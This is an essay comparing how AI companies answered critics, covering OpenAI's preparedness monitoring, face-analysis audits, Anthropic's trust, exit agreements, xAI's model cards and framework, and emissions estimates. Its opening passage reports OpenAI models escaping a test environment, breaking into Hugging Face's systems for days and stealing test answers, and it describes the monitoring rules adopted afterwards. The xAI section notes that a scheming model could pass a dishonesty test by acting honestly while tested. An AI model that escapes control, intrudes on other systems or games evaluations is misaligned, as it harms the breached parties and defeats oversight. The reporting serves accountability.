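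In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a security test. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, reportedly operated on their own for days. In the February dispute, OpenAI had said that the earlier model lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, returned to that claim after the attack, arguing that these models clearly had such autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, 2026).

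Fortune also asked OpenAI whether these models had reached "Critical", the higher danger level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A spokesperson didn't answer directly but promised a technical report after a review. That reply fails the first test, though a company may reasonably wait for the results of an investigation. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but acknowledged that one part of the definition called for exploits "of all severity levels" and that the ones in this attack might not qualify.

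In August, OpenAI did change the practice that the Midas Project had criticized. The company disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training and other model runs that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

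OpenAI attributed the urgency to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and stressed that the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that safeguards for such a model must catch and contain misaligned actions during internal development as well as after release. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was presenting alignment tests and close monitoring as a standard part of internal deployment.

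So OpenAI moved toward what the Midas Project had asked for, but apparently because of an accident and a more capable model. The attack doesn't prove that the February reading was wrong, since GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't involved, but it does suggest that the argument about autonomy gave OpenAI little room for error. The successors of a model with "no evidence" of long-range autonomy carried out a multi-day attack only five months later.

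OpenAI does better on the fourth test than its critics might expect. It volunteered that its rule was unclear and that its February monitoring fell short, and it later volunteered that the monitoring had gaps. But it wrote in the introduction to the February system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", and disclosed only much further into the document that these did not include adequate protection against misalignment.

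### Amazon and the face analysis audits

An older dispute concerns software that analyzes faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin type. All three systems, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ (a service of the Chinese company Megvii), did worst on darker-skinned women.

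Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in January 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. They retested the three original companies and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
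| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

For lighter-skinned men, no company's error rate reached 1% in either audit.

The three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru named all released more accurate versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, had error rates close to those it had found in the other three. This comparison is better evidence of the audit's influence than timing alone, although Amazon and Kairos may have differed from the other companies in ways besides not being audited.

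IBM's response shows why the second test matters even when a company accepts the criticism. IBM tested its new system on its own collection of similar photographs and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini then measured 17%. Different photographs and settings may explain part of the gap, but a reader who relied on IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

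Amazon disputed the audit. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at its cloud computing division, made three main objections.

Amazon argued that Raji and Buolamwini's audit could not show how accurate its face recognition was, because guessing someone's gender (face analysis) is a different task from matching a face against a database (face recognition). This was correct, and it was a useful warning to readers, because much of the public concern was about police use of recognition. But the audit had measured gender classification, which Amazon also sold. Buolamwini answered that bias in one kind of face software was a reason to check the others. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Amazon had not submitted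 its software, so those results support Buolamwini's general worry but don't measure Amazon's product.

Wood also objected that the researchers hadn't used the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommended to police. That threshold was for matching faces, so it had little bearing on a test of gender labels. It was also a weak safeguard. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, whose use of the software Amazon had featured on its blog, told Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold.

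His third objection was that the audit was out of date, because Amazon had updated the software in November 2018, after the test but before its publication. Amazon was right about this too. The natural answer would have been to publish new error rates by gender and skin type, but Wood instead reported that the updated software had produced no false matches when Amazon tested parliamentary photographs against a million other faces. That test measured recognition, which Wood had just insisted should not be confused with analysis. Amazon also said that an internal test had found no significant difference in gender classification between ethnic groups, but it gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the test.

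None of these objections identified a wrong number in the audit. In April 2019, dozens of AI researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, published a letter defending the audit and calling on Amazon to stop selling the technology to police.

In August 2019, Amazon announced that its software had become more accurate at identifying gender, the feature Raji and Buolamwini had tested. Companies routinely improve their software, so this isn't an admission, but it fits poorly with the claim that the audit had found nothing worth fixing. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, and in 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. The audit had helped make the technology controversial, but the suspension came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, two days after IBM left the business. Amazon said the suspension was meant to give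 Congress a chance to pass suitable rules.

### The article about Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect some of its directors. The company announced in 2023 that the Trust's share of the board would grow in stages to a majority within four years. It presented this as a way to keep safety from losing out to profit.

Stein-Perlman questioned the arrangement in May 2024 in a post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it had not published the trust agreement or said how large the supermajority had to be. For all outsiders knew, a few big investors might be able to overrule the trustees, who might then avoid doing anything that investors disliked. He didn't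 claim that this was so, only that Anthropic had not shown otherwise. He later obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. He found the voting thresholds in it mildly reassuring, but thought his concerns still stood in some form.

A few days after his first post, TIME published an article about the Trust. It paraphrased Brian Israel, Anthropic's former general counsel, as repeatedly telling investors that what had happened at OpenAI couldn't happen to them. Six months earlier, OpenAI's board had abruptly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within days. In the 2025 discussion of Remmelt Ellen's essay, the critic Ryan Greenblatt cited the TIME article while arguing that the Trust had formal control over its board seats but that Anthropic's leaders had a lot of influence over who filled them. An Anthropic employee called the article materially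 wrong.

The employee's reply only partly addresses this argument. It pointed out that Anthropic's website listed five directors for five seats and four trustees out of a possible five, and said it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. Anyone could check those numbers, and they are enough to answer a complaint about vacancies, but not to show who influenced the choices. Greenblatt suspected that the process had taken much longer than a few months, and noted that the Trust still had one more seat to decide before it would have chosen a majority of the board.

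The employee was right that the Trust hadn't missed a deadline, and Greenblatt conceded this. But the employee didn't list the article's errors, so readers couldn't tell which of its claims to discard.

If Greenblatt was right that those errors suited Anthropic and that the company didn't correct them, Anthropic fails the fourth test here. But it may have privately asked TIME for changes. And an employee who comments on a forum in their own time isn't responsible for the company's press corrections.

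It isn't obvious which errors would have been convenient for the company, because it could gain from leaving uncorrected the impression that the Trust is weak or the impression that it is strong. Investors worried about another OpenAI crisis would like to hear that it is weak, while people worried about safety would like to hear that it is strong. TIME's article had something for both groups, since it described the Trust as a check on the company but concluded that its influence was limited.

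The Trust appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board in May 2024. It appointed Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings a year later, six days after Garrison Lovely pointed out the empty seat. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority. That was within the four years Anthropic had given itself, so the complaint about delay no longer applies. Stein-Perlman's question about what stockholders could do if the Trust ever used its majority against them is still unanswered.

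### How the replies compare

| Reply | Addresses the central claim? | Evidence outsiders can check? | Later change? | Corrects errors in its own favor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Partly. The framework is public, but the evidence on autonomy was indirect. | Monitoring, yes, after the Hugging Face attack. The promised rewording had not appeared by August. | Partly |
| IBM on the first face audit | Yes | Partly. Outsiders measured a much higher error rate. | Yes | No sign of it |
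| Amazon on the second face audit | Mostly no | No | Yes, for reasons that remain unclear | No sign of it |
| Anthropic employee on the Trust | Partly | Yes on the board seats, no on TIME's errors | Yes, the Trust now has its majority | No public sign of it |

Amazon's reply comes closest to a deflection, even though two of its three objections were accurate. OpenAI's reply did answer the charge, but it asked readers to trust the company about what it had meant and what its model couldn't do. The employee corrected a real mistake about the deadline, which left the argument about influence mostly unchanged.

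The companies could have supplied the missing evidence far more easily than their critics could. OpenAI would know whether anyone had applied the autonomy condition before February 2026, and a dated internal document might have settled what the rule meant. Amazon could have run its updated software on the researchers' categories and published the results. A company may have good reasons to withhold evidence, such as confidentiality or legal advice. But if its reply depends on evidence that only it has, and it neither produces that evidence nor explains why it can't, readers have little reason to treat the critic's claim as refuted.

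## Does accuracy decide which critiques change what a lab does?

In the seven cases compared here, a critique's accuracy corresponds only loosely to whether the company acted on it. The cost of the remedy and the pressure from people the company can't ignore each fit the outcomes slightly better. A company's first reply is a poor guide to what it will do next. Amazon, for example, rejected an accurate audit of its face software and then improved the feature the researchers had measured.

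The cases are hand-picked, so they can't show what causes a lab to act. People also tend to remember critiques that worked, which makes success look more common than it is. But a few cases can refute a rule that allows no exceptions, and some show how a company came to act.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Several prominent employees had just resigned, and the agreement helped explain why former staff said so little.

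OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even from people who refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for canceling vested equity, apologized, and said he "did not know this was happening". He added that staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that any former employee who was worried could contact him.

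None of this contradicted Piper, who had written that people could lose their equity, not that anyone had. The threat of losing it could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out.

On May 22, Vox published some of the documents. OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. In two cases, it gave people only seven days to accept long, complicated terms. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, for the holding company that managed the equity, and the papers gave OpenAI broad power over that equity. Business Insider contrasted them with his statement that he hadn't known. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he lied, but it made his claim of ignorance much weaker.

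The following day, six days after the first report, OpenAI began telling former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, unless it had made the same promise to them. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

Both of Piper's reports were accurate, but they got different results. After the first, Altman offered to help worried people one at a time. OpenAI released nearly everyone only after readers could see the contracts, so proof seems to have mattered more than accuracy alone. The company also had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because its current employees held the same kind of equity and faced the same threat. OpenAI could remove that threat without delaying a model or hiring anyone.

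The reporting may also have had a longer effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after the press revealed the restrictive terms.

### Anthropic's confidential agreements

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic, too, had asked at least some employees to promise not to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. He said he was relying on private information he couldn't share, so his readers had much less evidence for judging the claim than Piper's readers did.

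Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied within days that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had come to see that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

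Habryka objected to the word "unclear", replying to McCandlish that the agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden people to mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee who now works at Google DeepMind, confirmed that his own agreement had been explicit about this and that Anthropic had since released him from it. McCandlish then wrote that the company wasn't claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". Habryka complained that this still didn't answer his question of whether Anthropic had asked employees to sign one. But the company had given people permission to speak, which did more to help outsiders find out than a direct answer could have.

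Anthropic began removing the terms on June 1, about a month before Habryka's post, so the post can't have prompted the removal. It more plausibly prompted the public acknowledgement and the general permission to talk. June 1 was also ten days after Vox published OpenAI's documents, which suggests that the scandal led Anthropic to review its own contracts, although McCandlish did not say so. If so, an accurate critique of one lab changed the conduct of another lab it hadn't mentioned. After *Gender Shades*, by contrast, the companies it hadn't named still had high error rates.

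### xAI's missing model card

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, which xAI calls a model card. Safety researchers at two competitors objected in public, and Al-Sibai quotes both in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but called the situation "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic pointed out that other labs had also published cards late, but wrote that they at least did something to assess safety before release and document the results, and that "xAI does not".

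Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Whether this exposed an error depends on what Marks meant. Hendrycks contradicted him if he meant that xAI hadn't tested Grok 4 at all, but Marks was right if he meant that xAI hadn't both tested it and documented the results. Marks probably allowed for some testing, since he wondered elsewhere what tests the company had run. Outsiders couldn't check whether xAI had tested the model, because they would have looked in the missing card. xAI could most easily refute the claim that it had run no tests by publishing the documentation its critics wanted.

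Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that xAI and other labs promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about their risk assessments. xAI did not tell her whether a model card for Grok 4 existed or would be published.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on August 20. It reported that the version for developers scored 60% on a test of practical virology without safeguards, compared with 22.1% for human experts. The model also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, by 47% to 38.4%. Marks had asked whether the hidden results would call for extra safeguards, and xAI said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests because of these abilities.

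The critics may not deserve the credit. xAI (2025) had published a draft safety framework in February and promised an update within three months, so the update was already late. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) reports that on July 31 the company agreed to sign part of a European code meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's duties for general-purpose models took effect two days later. In the card, xAI noted that its results covered versions available in the EU, and it didn't credit any critic.

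xAI kept publishing model cards, whatever prompted the first one. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) appeared the next April and reused the company's earlier test of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### The critique xAI did not answer

xAI published a finished safety framework with the Grok 4 model card. About two weeks later, Zach Stein-Perlman called the framework "profoundly unserious" and raised two main objections to it in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

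One critique concerned xAI's rule for deciding whether a model might escape human control. xAI (2025) wrote that it would deploy a model if its dishonesty rate on the MASK test was "less than 1 out of 2". MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the tester tells the model to promote the San Diego Zoo and asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths, then asks the same question neutrally. The model is lying if it answers yes while promoting the zoo and no when asked neutrally.

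Stein-Perlman argued that this had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A model that tells a customer what its employer wants it to say isn't necessarily pursuing its own aims, and a model that was secretly pursuing its own aims could behave honestly during the test. He also thought the limit was far too high. Evasions and refusals don't count as lies, so a model can pass while giving few honest answers. Grok 2 lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14%. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, which was within the limit.

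He also objected to xAI's claim that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its most important model information. He found this implausible and noted that xAI had offered no evidence. On the day xAI made the claim, journalists reported that the company had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of users' conversations. The following week, Musk said an engineer had taken xAI's entire code repository. Stein-Perlman suggested that xAI let an auditor examine its security and comment publicly without revealing sensitive details.

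He quoted the framework correctly. His judgment of MASK was an inference, but he explained it, and readers could check it against the questions. He showed that xAI had given people little reason to trust its security, but he couldn't show that the security was inadequate. He reported that xAI hadn't replied and that he had heard no disagreement from anyone else.

A later coda to the LessWrong copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* made the claim that was easiest to check, that xAI had released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the model posed little danger because it was less capable than Grok 4 and people would mostly use it for programming. That may be true, but xAI's rule on dishonesty had no exception for weaker or specialized models. Rocket Drew reported the violation in The Information the same week that California's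 governor signed SB 53.

xAI then had a good opportunity to fix the rule. In the framework it prepared for SB 53 at the end of December, xAI (2025) kept the dishonesty limit exactly as it was. It repeated the security claim too, adding a sentence that listed encryption, access controls and monitoring. That was slightly more explanation than before, but it wasn't evidence that the measures worked.

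In June 2026, xAI dropped the numerical limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions from its next framework (xAI, 2026). The new criteria for acceptable risk contain no comparable numbers, which makes it harder for anyone to catch xAI breaking them. In the same framework, xAI described testing agents in controlled environments and having human experts attack its models, and it named a US government security standard and a type of outside security assessment. These additions were somewhat closer to the stronger testing and outside evidence Stein-Perlman had wanted, but xAI took much of the new structure and vocabulary from the European code, which it cited in footnotes.

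Stein-Perlman observed one improvement much sooner. Grok 4 gave him detailed instructions for making the nerve agent sarin when he asked, but refused when he tried again about a week later. He mentioned the refusal in the critique, so xAI apparently made the change before he published. The company may just have been finishing the safeguards it had announced in August.

Stein-Perlman has not maintained AI Lab Watch, his scorecard of how labs handled safety, since September 2025, the month he criticized xAI. He had compared xAI's documents more closely than anyone else, but he was no longer scoring it regularly by the time it reissued the lines he had objected to. The Future of Life Institute still grades the labs. In July 2026, xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the institute's index and received a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities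 grow* (2026).

### A carbon estimate that was 88 times too high

The next two cases come from environmental criticism, not safety criticism. They are useful because the errors are large, numerical and undisputed.

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, estimated the emissions from developing several language models. Its most famous figure was 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. That was the estimate for an automated search in which Google tried many model designs to find a better one.

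Google had reported that the search took 979 million training steps, and that its base model needed 10 hours on one of its chips for every 300,000 steps. Strubell and her coauthors multiplied this out to about 32,600 hours. They converted that to 274,120 hours on a machine with eight ordinary graphics processors, then accounted for the machine's power use, the data center's overhead and the average emissions of US electricity:

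274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 × 0.954 lb per kWh ≈ 626,000 lb

David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, corrected the estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), putting the true figure at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower than Strubell's. Google had run the search on small stand-in models rather than full-size ones, so each step took far less work than Strubell had assumed, which accounted for a factor of nearly 19. Google's chips and data centers were also more efficient than the averages she had used, which accounted for a factor of nearly five. She couldn't have measured either difference from outside Google.

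Many readers made a much bigger mistake by applying the estimate for the whole search to the training of one model. MIT Technology Review's headline, for example, said that training "a single AI model" could emit as much carbon as five cars. Google's researchers later put the emissions from training one version of the resulting model at about 2.4 kilograms, roughly 120,000 times less than that estimate.

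The dispute led a company to publish measurements. Patterson's team reported the energy use and emissions of four large Google models and, with information from OpenAI, those of GPT-3. They also said they were working to be more open in future papers. Their long discussion of Strubell's estimate makes her influence clear. Training GPT-3 had produced about 552 tons of emissions, nearly twice her figure for the search. Her estimate for that one project was badly wrong, but training a large model could produce emissions on that scale.

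Only some labs adopted the practice. Google reported emissions for its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta did so for LLaMA in 2023. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, also from 2023, omitted even the hardware and the amount of computing power.

Strubell's main recommendation, that researchers should report how much computation their models need, didn't depend on the mistaken number. The mistake may even have encouraged such reporting, because Google could refute the estimate only with data that outsiders lacked, and the data made the company look better. If Strubell's figure had been 88 times too low, Google would have had far less reason to correct it.

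### A water comparison in the wrong unit

Karen Hao made an even larger error in *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI and its industry. She wrote that a data center Google had planned in Cerrillos, in Chile's capital region, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents.

Google had asked permission to draw up to 169 liters a second, or about 5.3 billion liters a year. If that were a thousand times what the residents used, each resident would be using about a sixth of a liter a day, less than a glass of water. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI's environmental effects, pointed out the error in November 2025. Hao traced it to a figure for the residents' consumption that was labeled as liters but should have been cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger, and she issued a correction.

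With the right unit, the data center's maximum permitted water use was roughly equal to the residents' use. Masley argued that it would actually have used about a fifth as much as the residents, because data centers usually stay well below their permitted maximum. Hao's broader concern, that a dry region might not want to share its drinking water with a data center, still applies after the correction but is much less dramatic.

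Google abandoned the design eight months before Hao's book came out, so her mistake can't have affected that decision. Residents had campaigned against the design for years. In February 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly revoked the permit and required a new assessment that took climate change into account. That September, Google announced that it would restart the application with air cooling, which needs far less water.

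No company is known to have changed a policy or released data because of the error or its correction. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 milliliters of water, but that was before anyone had found Hao's mistake. Masley corrected Hao using only public figures and arithmetic, whereas correcting Strubell had required Google's records.

### Comparing the cases

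The seventh case is Mikhail Samin's retracted post about ASL-4, a flawed critique that got a quick answer but no known change.

| | The company acted | No change traced to the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, as far as outsiders can tell | OpenAI's exit agreements; Anthropic's confidential agreements; xAI's missing card | xAI's safety framework |
| Flawed | The carbon estimate | The water comparison; the ASL-4 post |

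"Acted" means only that the company did something the critic wanted after the criticism became public. European law may have been the reason for xAI's card.

| Case | Critic's evidence | Cost of the remedy | Staff sympathy | Outside pressure | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Leaked contracts | Low | Probably high, since staff held the same equity | High | Changed |
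| Anthropic's agreements | Private information, later confirmed by a former employee | Low | Unknown | Moderate, soon after the OpenAI scandal | Changed, though the change began earlier |
| xAI's missing card | An absence anyone could check | Low, if it had run the tests | Unknown; an adviser defended the company | High, from the press, competitors' staff and EU law | Changed |
| xAI's framework | xAI's own documents | High for better tests and security, low for new wording | Unknown | Low at first | No reply; later revisions followed new laws |
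| Carbon estimate | A calculation with wrong assumptions | Low, since Google had the data | Mixed; researchers rejected the number but supported disclosure | High | Answered, with new measurements |
| Water comparison | A figure in the wrong unit | High, a new cooling system | Unknown | High, but mostly before the book | None known |
| ASL-4 post | A secondhand claim about the policy | Low for a note on a web page | Unknown; one employee disputed the claim | Low | Answered |

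Accuracy matches the outcome in five of the seven cases, all except xAI's framework and the carbon estimate. How easy the fix was matches in six, all except the ASL-4 post, where Anthropic could easily have added a line to its web page but didn't. Strong outside pressure also matches in six, all except the water comparison, if the moderate pressure on Anthropic counts as strong.

A difference of one case means little. Even a factor with no bearing on the outcome, assigned by tossing a coin for each case, would match at least six of seven about 6% of the time:

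(7 + 1) / 2⁷ ≈ 0.06

With four such factors, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will do that well. The rater also already knew how each case ended, which makes a good match easier to find.

### Cost, pressure and proof

Comparing two critiques of the same company avoids some of these problems. xAI faced both critiques within about two months, under the same leadership. In July, critics wanted a document that competitors already published, and xAI produced it within six weeks of the release. In September, Stein-Perlman wanted the company to rethink how it tested for loss of control and to prove that its security worked. Four months later, xAI had added one sentence. Both critiques were broadly accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The effort required could explain it, because writing up tests takes much less work than building a safety program. But the July critics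 also had more press attention and a European deadline on their side, and it's impossible to tell from this comparison which of these factors mattered.

Companies sometimes accept expensive remedies. Google gave up its cooling design after a court blocked the permit, and OpenAI accepted wider monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Both companies were responding to something much more forceful than a published critique. A critic without that kind of pressure behind them may do better to ask for a small but worthwhile change.

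Staff sympathy might matter a lot, but outsiders rarely see it. Even at OpenAI, the main evidence that employees pushed for the change is that they had an obvious interest in it.

Accuracy still limits what a company can say in reply. Altman could apologize for OpenAI's contracts but couldn't deny them, and McCandlish's word "unclear" held up only until people who had seen the agreements described them. Samin's mistake let an Anthropic employee answer him without discussing the withdrawn promise. An accurate critic can rule out easy replies, but a company that feels no pressure can decline to reply at all, as xAI did.

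A fairer test would use a complete set of critiques rather than only famous ones. Stein-Perlman's posts at AI Lab Watch could be the sample, since they cover several labs and many received little attention. One group of researchers could rate each critique's accuracy and how hard its remedy would be to carry out, without knowing what happened next, while another group recorded what the lab did over the following year.

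## How can critics catch errors before and after publishing, and at what cost?

Mikhail Samin could have caught his mistake about ASL-4 by searching Anthropic's policy for the term, but Emma Strubell would have needed Google's records to catch her overestimate of its carbon emissions. A critic working alone might miss many other errors that someone at the company could point out in minutes. Two projects that grade AI companies let the companies supply facts, and one has counted the outcomes when companies objected.

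### When companies can contest their scores

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its main model. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, though some indicators concern risks and safeguards. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, using only what the company had made public by September 15, 2023, and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores.

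Some of that agreement is due to chance. The average company earned 37 points, and two people who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about 53% of the time (0.37² + 0.63²). The researchers' agreement was about two-thirds of the way from that level to 100%. They generally differed because one had overlooked something or they had read an indicator differently, and they settled the score by discussion.

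The team then sent each company its scores, with the sources and reasoning behind them, and gave it two business weeks to object. All ten replied, and eight contested specific scores. On average, those eight contested 8.75 scores each and gained 1.25 points. In total, that is 70 contested scores and ten extra points, so roughly one objection in seven succeeded.

This should not be read as an error rate. Many of the objections showed that a company had misunderstood an indicator, and Bommasani's team responded by rewriting the definition or explanation and leaving the score alone. Companies also had no reason to contest points they had received by mistake, so the process would rarely find scores that were too high. The team published the source and justification for every score, so rivals and readers can challenge a generous one, but they have less reason to check than a company has to contest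 its own low score.

The gains were much larger two years later. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points during the response phase, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Careless scoring doesn't explain the larger gains, since the scorers agreed with each other 89.4% of the time, more than in any earlier edition. However, the team had replaced or altered all but nine of the indicators, so comparisons between editions aren't exact.

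What had changed was the purpose of the response phase. In 2023 a company could only point to information that was already public. From 2024 on, the team asked companies to write transparency reports, and they could reveal new facts in the process. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated what they had disclosed on an average of 18.9 indicators. A score can rise for several reasons, and only some of them mean that the first score was wrong:

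| What happens after the company sees its score | Was the first score wrong? |
|---|---|
| It points to a public page that both scorers overlooked. | Yes |
| It explains an unclear sentence in its own report. | Not on the evidence the scorers had |
| It publishes a fact it had kept private. | No |
| It persuades the scorers to read an indicator differently. | That depends on which reading is better |
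| The scorers notice that they were stricter with this company than with others. | Yes, by their own standard |

Disputes about definitions can be hard to settle even when everyone knows the facts. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was scored on a model called BLOOMZ. Researchers had carefully documented the emissions from building BLOOM, the model it was based on. But nobody had disclosed the additional environmental impact of turning BLOOM into BLOOMZ, so Hugging Face got no point for that indicator. A critic could reasonably have written either that Hugging Face had been open about its models' environmental impact or that it hadn't.

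There is better evidence of how much careful researchers overlook. Wan's team spent weeks searching for public information about six companies that hadn't submitted reports, and had an AI agent do the same search. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and the team found information that the agent had missed on eight. Not every fact the team missed would have changed a score. The agent was better at finding facts scattered across many pages, while the researchers seemed better at reading a few long documents closely. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found.

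### An objection the companies were unlikely to raise

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) criticized the index almost at once in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, thinks of transparency as "openness in good faith" and wrote that the index defined it in a way that suited technology companies. The copy on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, calls many of the index's claims misleading in both "spirit and facts" and argues that the index really measured how well companies documented commercial products.

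The scores partly support this complaint. Stability AI had released both its model and the data used to train it, while OpenAI had withheld even the size of GPT-4. OpenAI still scored one point higher, because it disclosed enough about the model's abilities and risks to make up for disclosing little about how it built the model. That result is reasonable if transparency means answering many kinds of questions, but strange if it means letting people inspect the model. However, the two highest scores went to companies that released their models openly.

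Most of the companies had little reason to raise this objection, since a definition that suits them doesn't hurt their scores. A critic who shows a draft only to its subject will tend to hear about unfair details but may never hear that the whole approach is too lenient, so someone with the opposite interest has to read it too.

The index's creators have since conceded some related points. They had already acknowledged in 2023 that yes-or-no scoring could leave out valuable information. In 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote that earlier editions had awarded points for disclosures that weren't useful, such as the statement that a language model can generate text. They made several indicators stricter, and now require published code and prompts before they count a test as reproducible by outsiders. They also describe the index as an instrument for measuring companies, which is close to what the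 critics said it was. But they attribute the revisions to experience with the first two editions and to changes in the industry, so it's unclear whether the critique influenced them.

### Asking for facts before grading

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on six subjects, including risk assessment and governance. The Institute emailed the companies a survey on April 20, finished collecting evidence on June 3, and sent everything to the experts that day. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. The Institute published their answers in full, along with the evidence it gave the experts. Its description of the method mentions no later stage at which a company can dispute the evidence or its grade.

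| | Transparency index, 2025 | Safety index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether a company discloses each of 100 things | How well a company handles safety, in the experts' judgment |
| Who decides | Two team members for each score | Seven experts, each grading the subjects they know |
| What companies can do beforehand | Submit a report (7 of 13 did) | Answer a survey (5 of 9 did) |
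| What they can do afterwards | Dispute any score before publication | No formal stage |
| What readers can check | The final report on each company | The evidence and survey answers, but not individual experts' grades |

The Institute's approach has the advantage that companies can't lobby to raise a grade they haven't seen. Letter grades leave more room for lobbying than yes-or-no scores, because an expert who gives Meta a D for governance has weighed many things at once, and no single document could prove that the grade should have been a C.

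But a survey can't catch mistakes that the assessors make after it comes back. For example, the Institute's summer report has a small mistake in OpenAI's overall grade, which is C in a table but C+ in the text. The table is almost certainly right, because OpenAI scored 2.28, a C+ starts at 2.3, and the other grades show that the Institute rounds down. Letting OpenAI review the report might not have helped, since the mistake is in OpenAI's favor.

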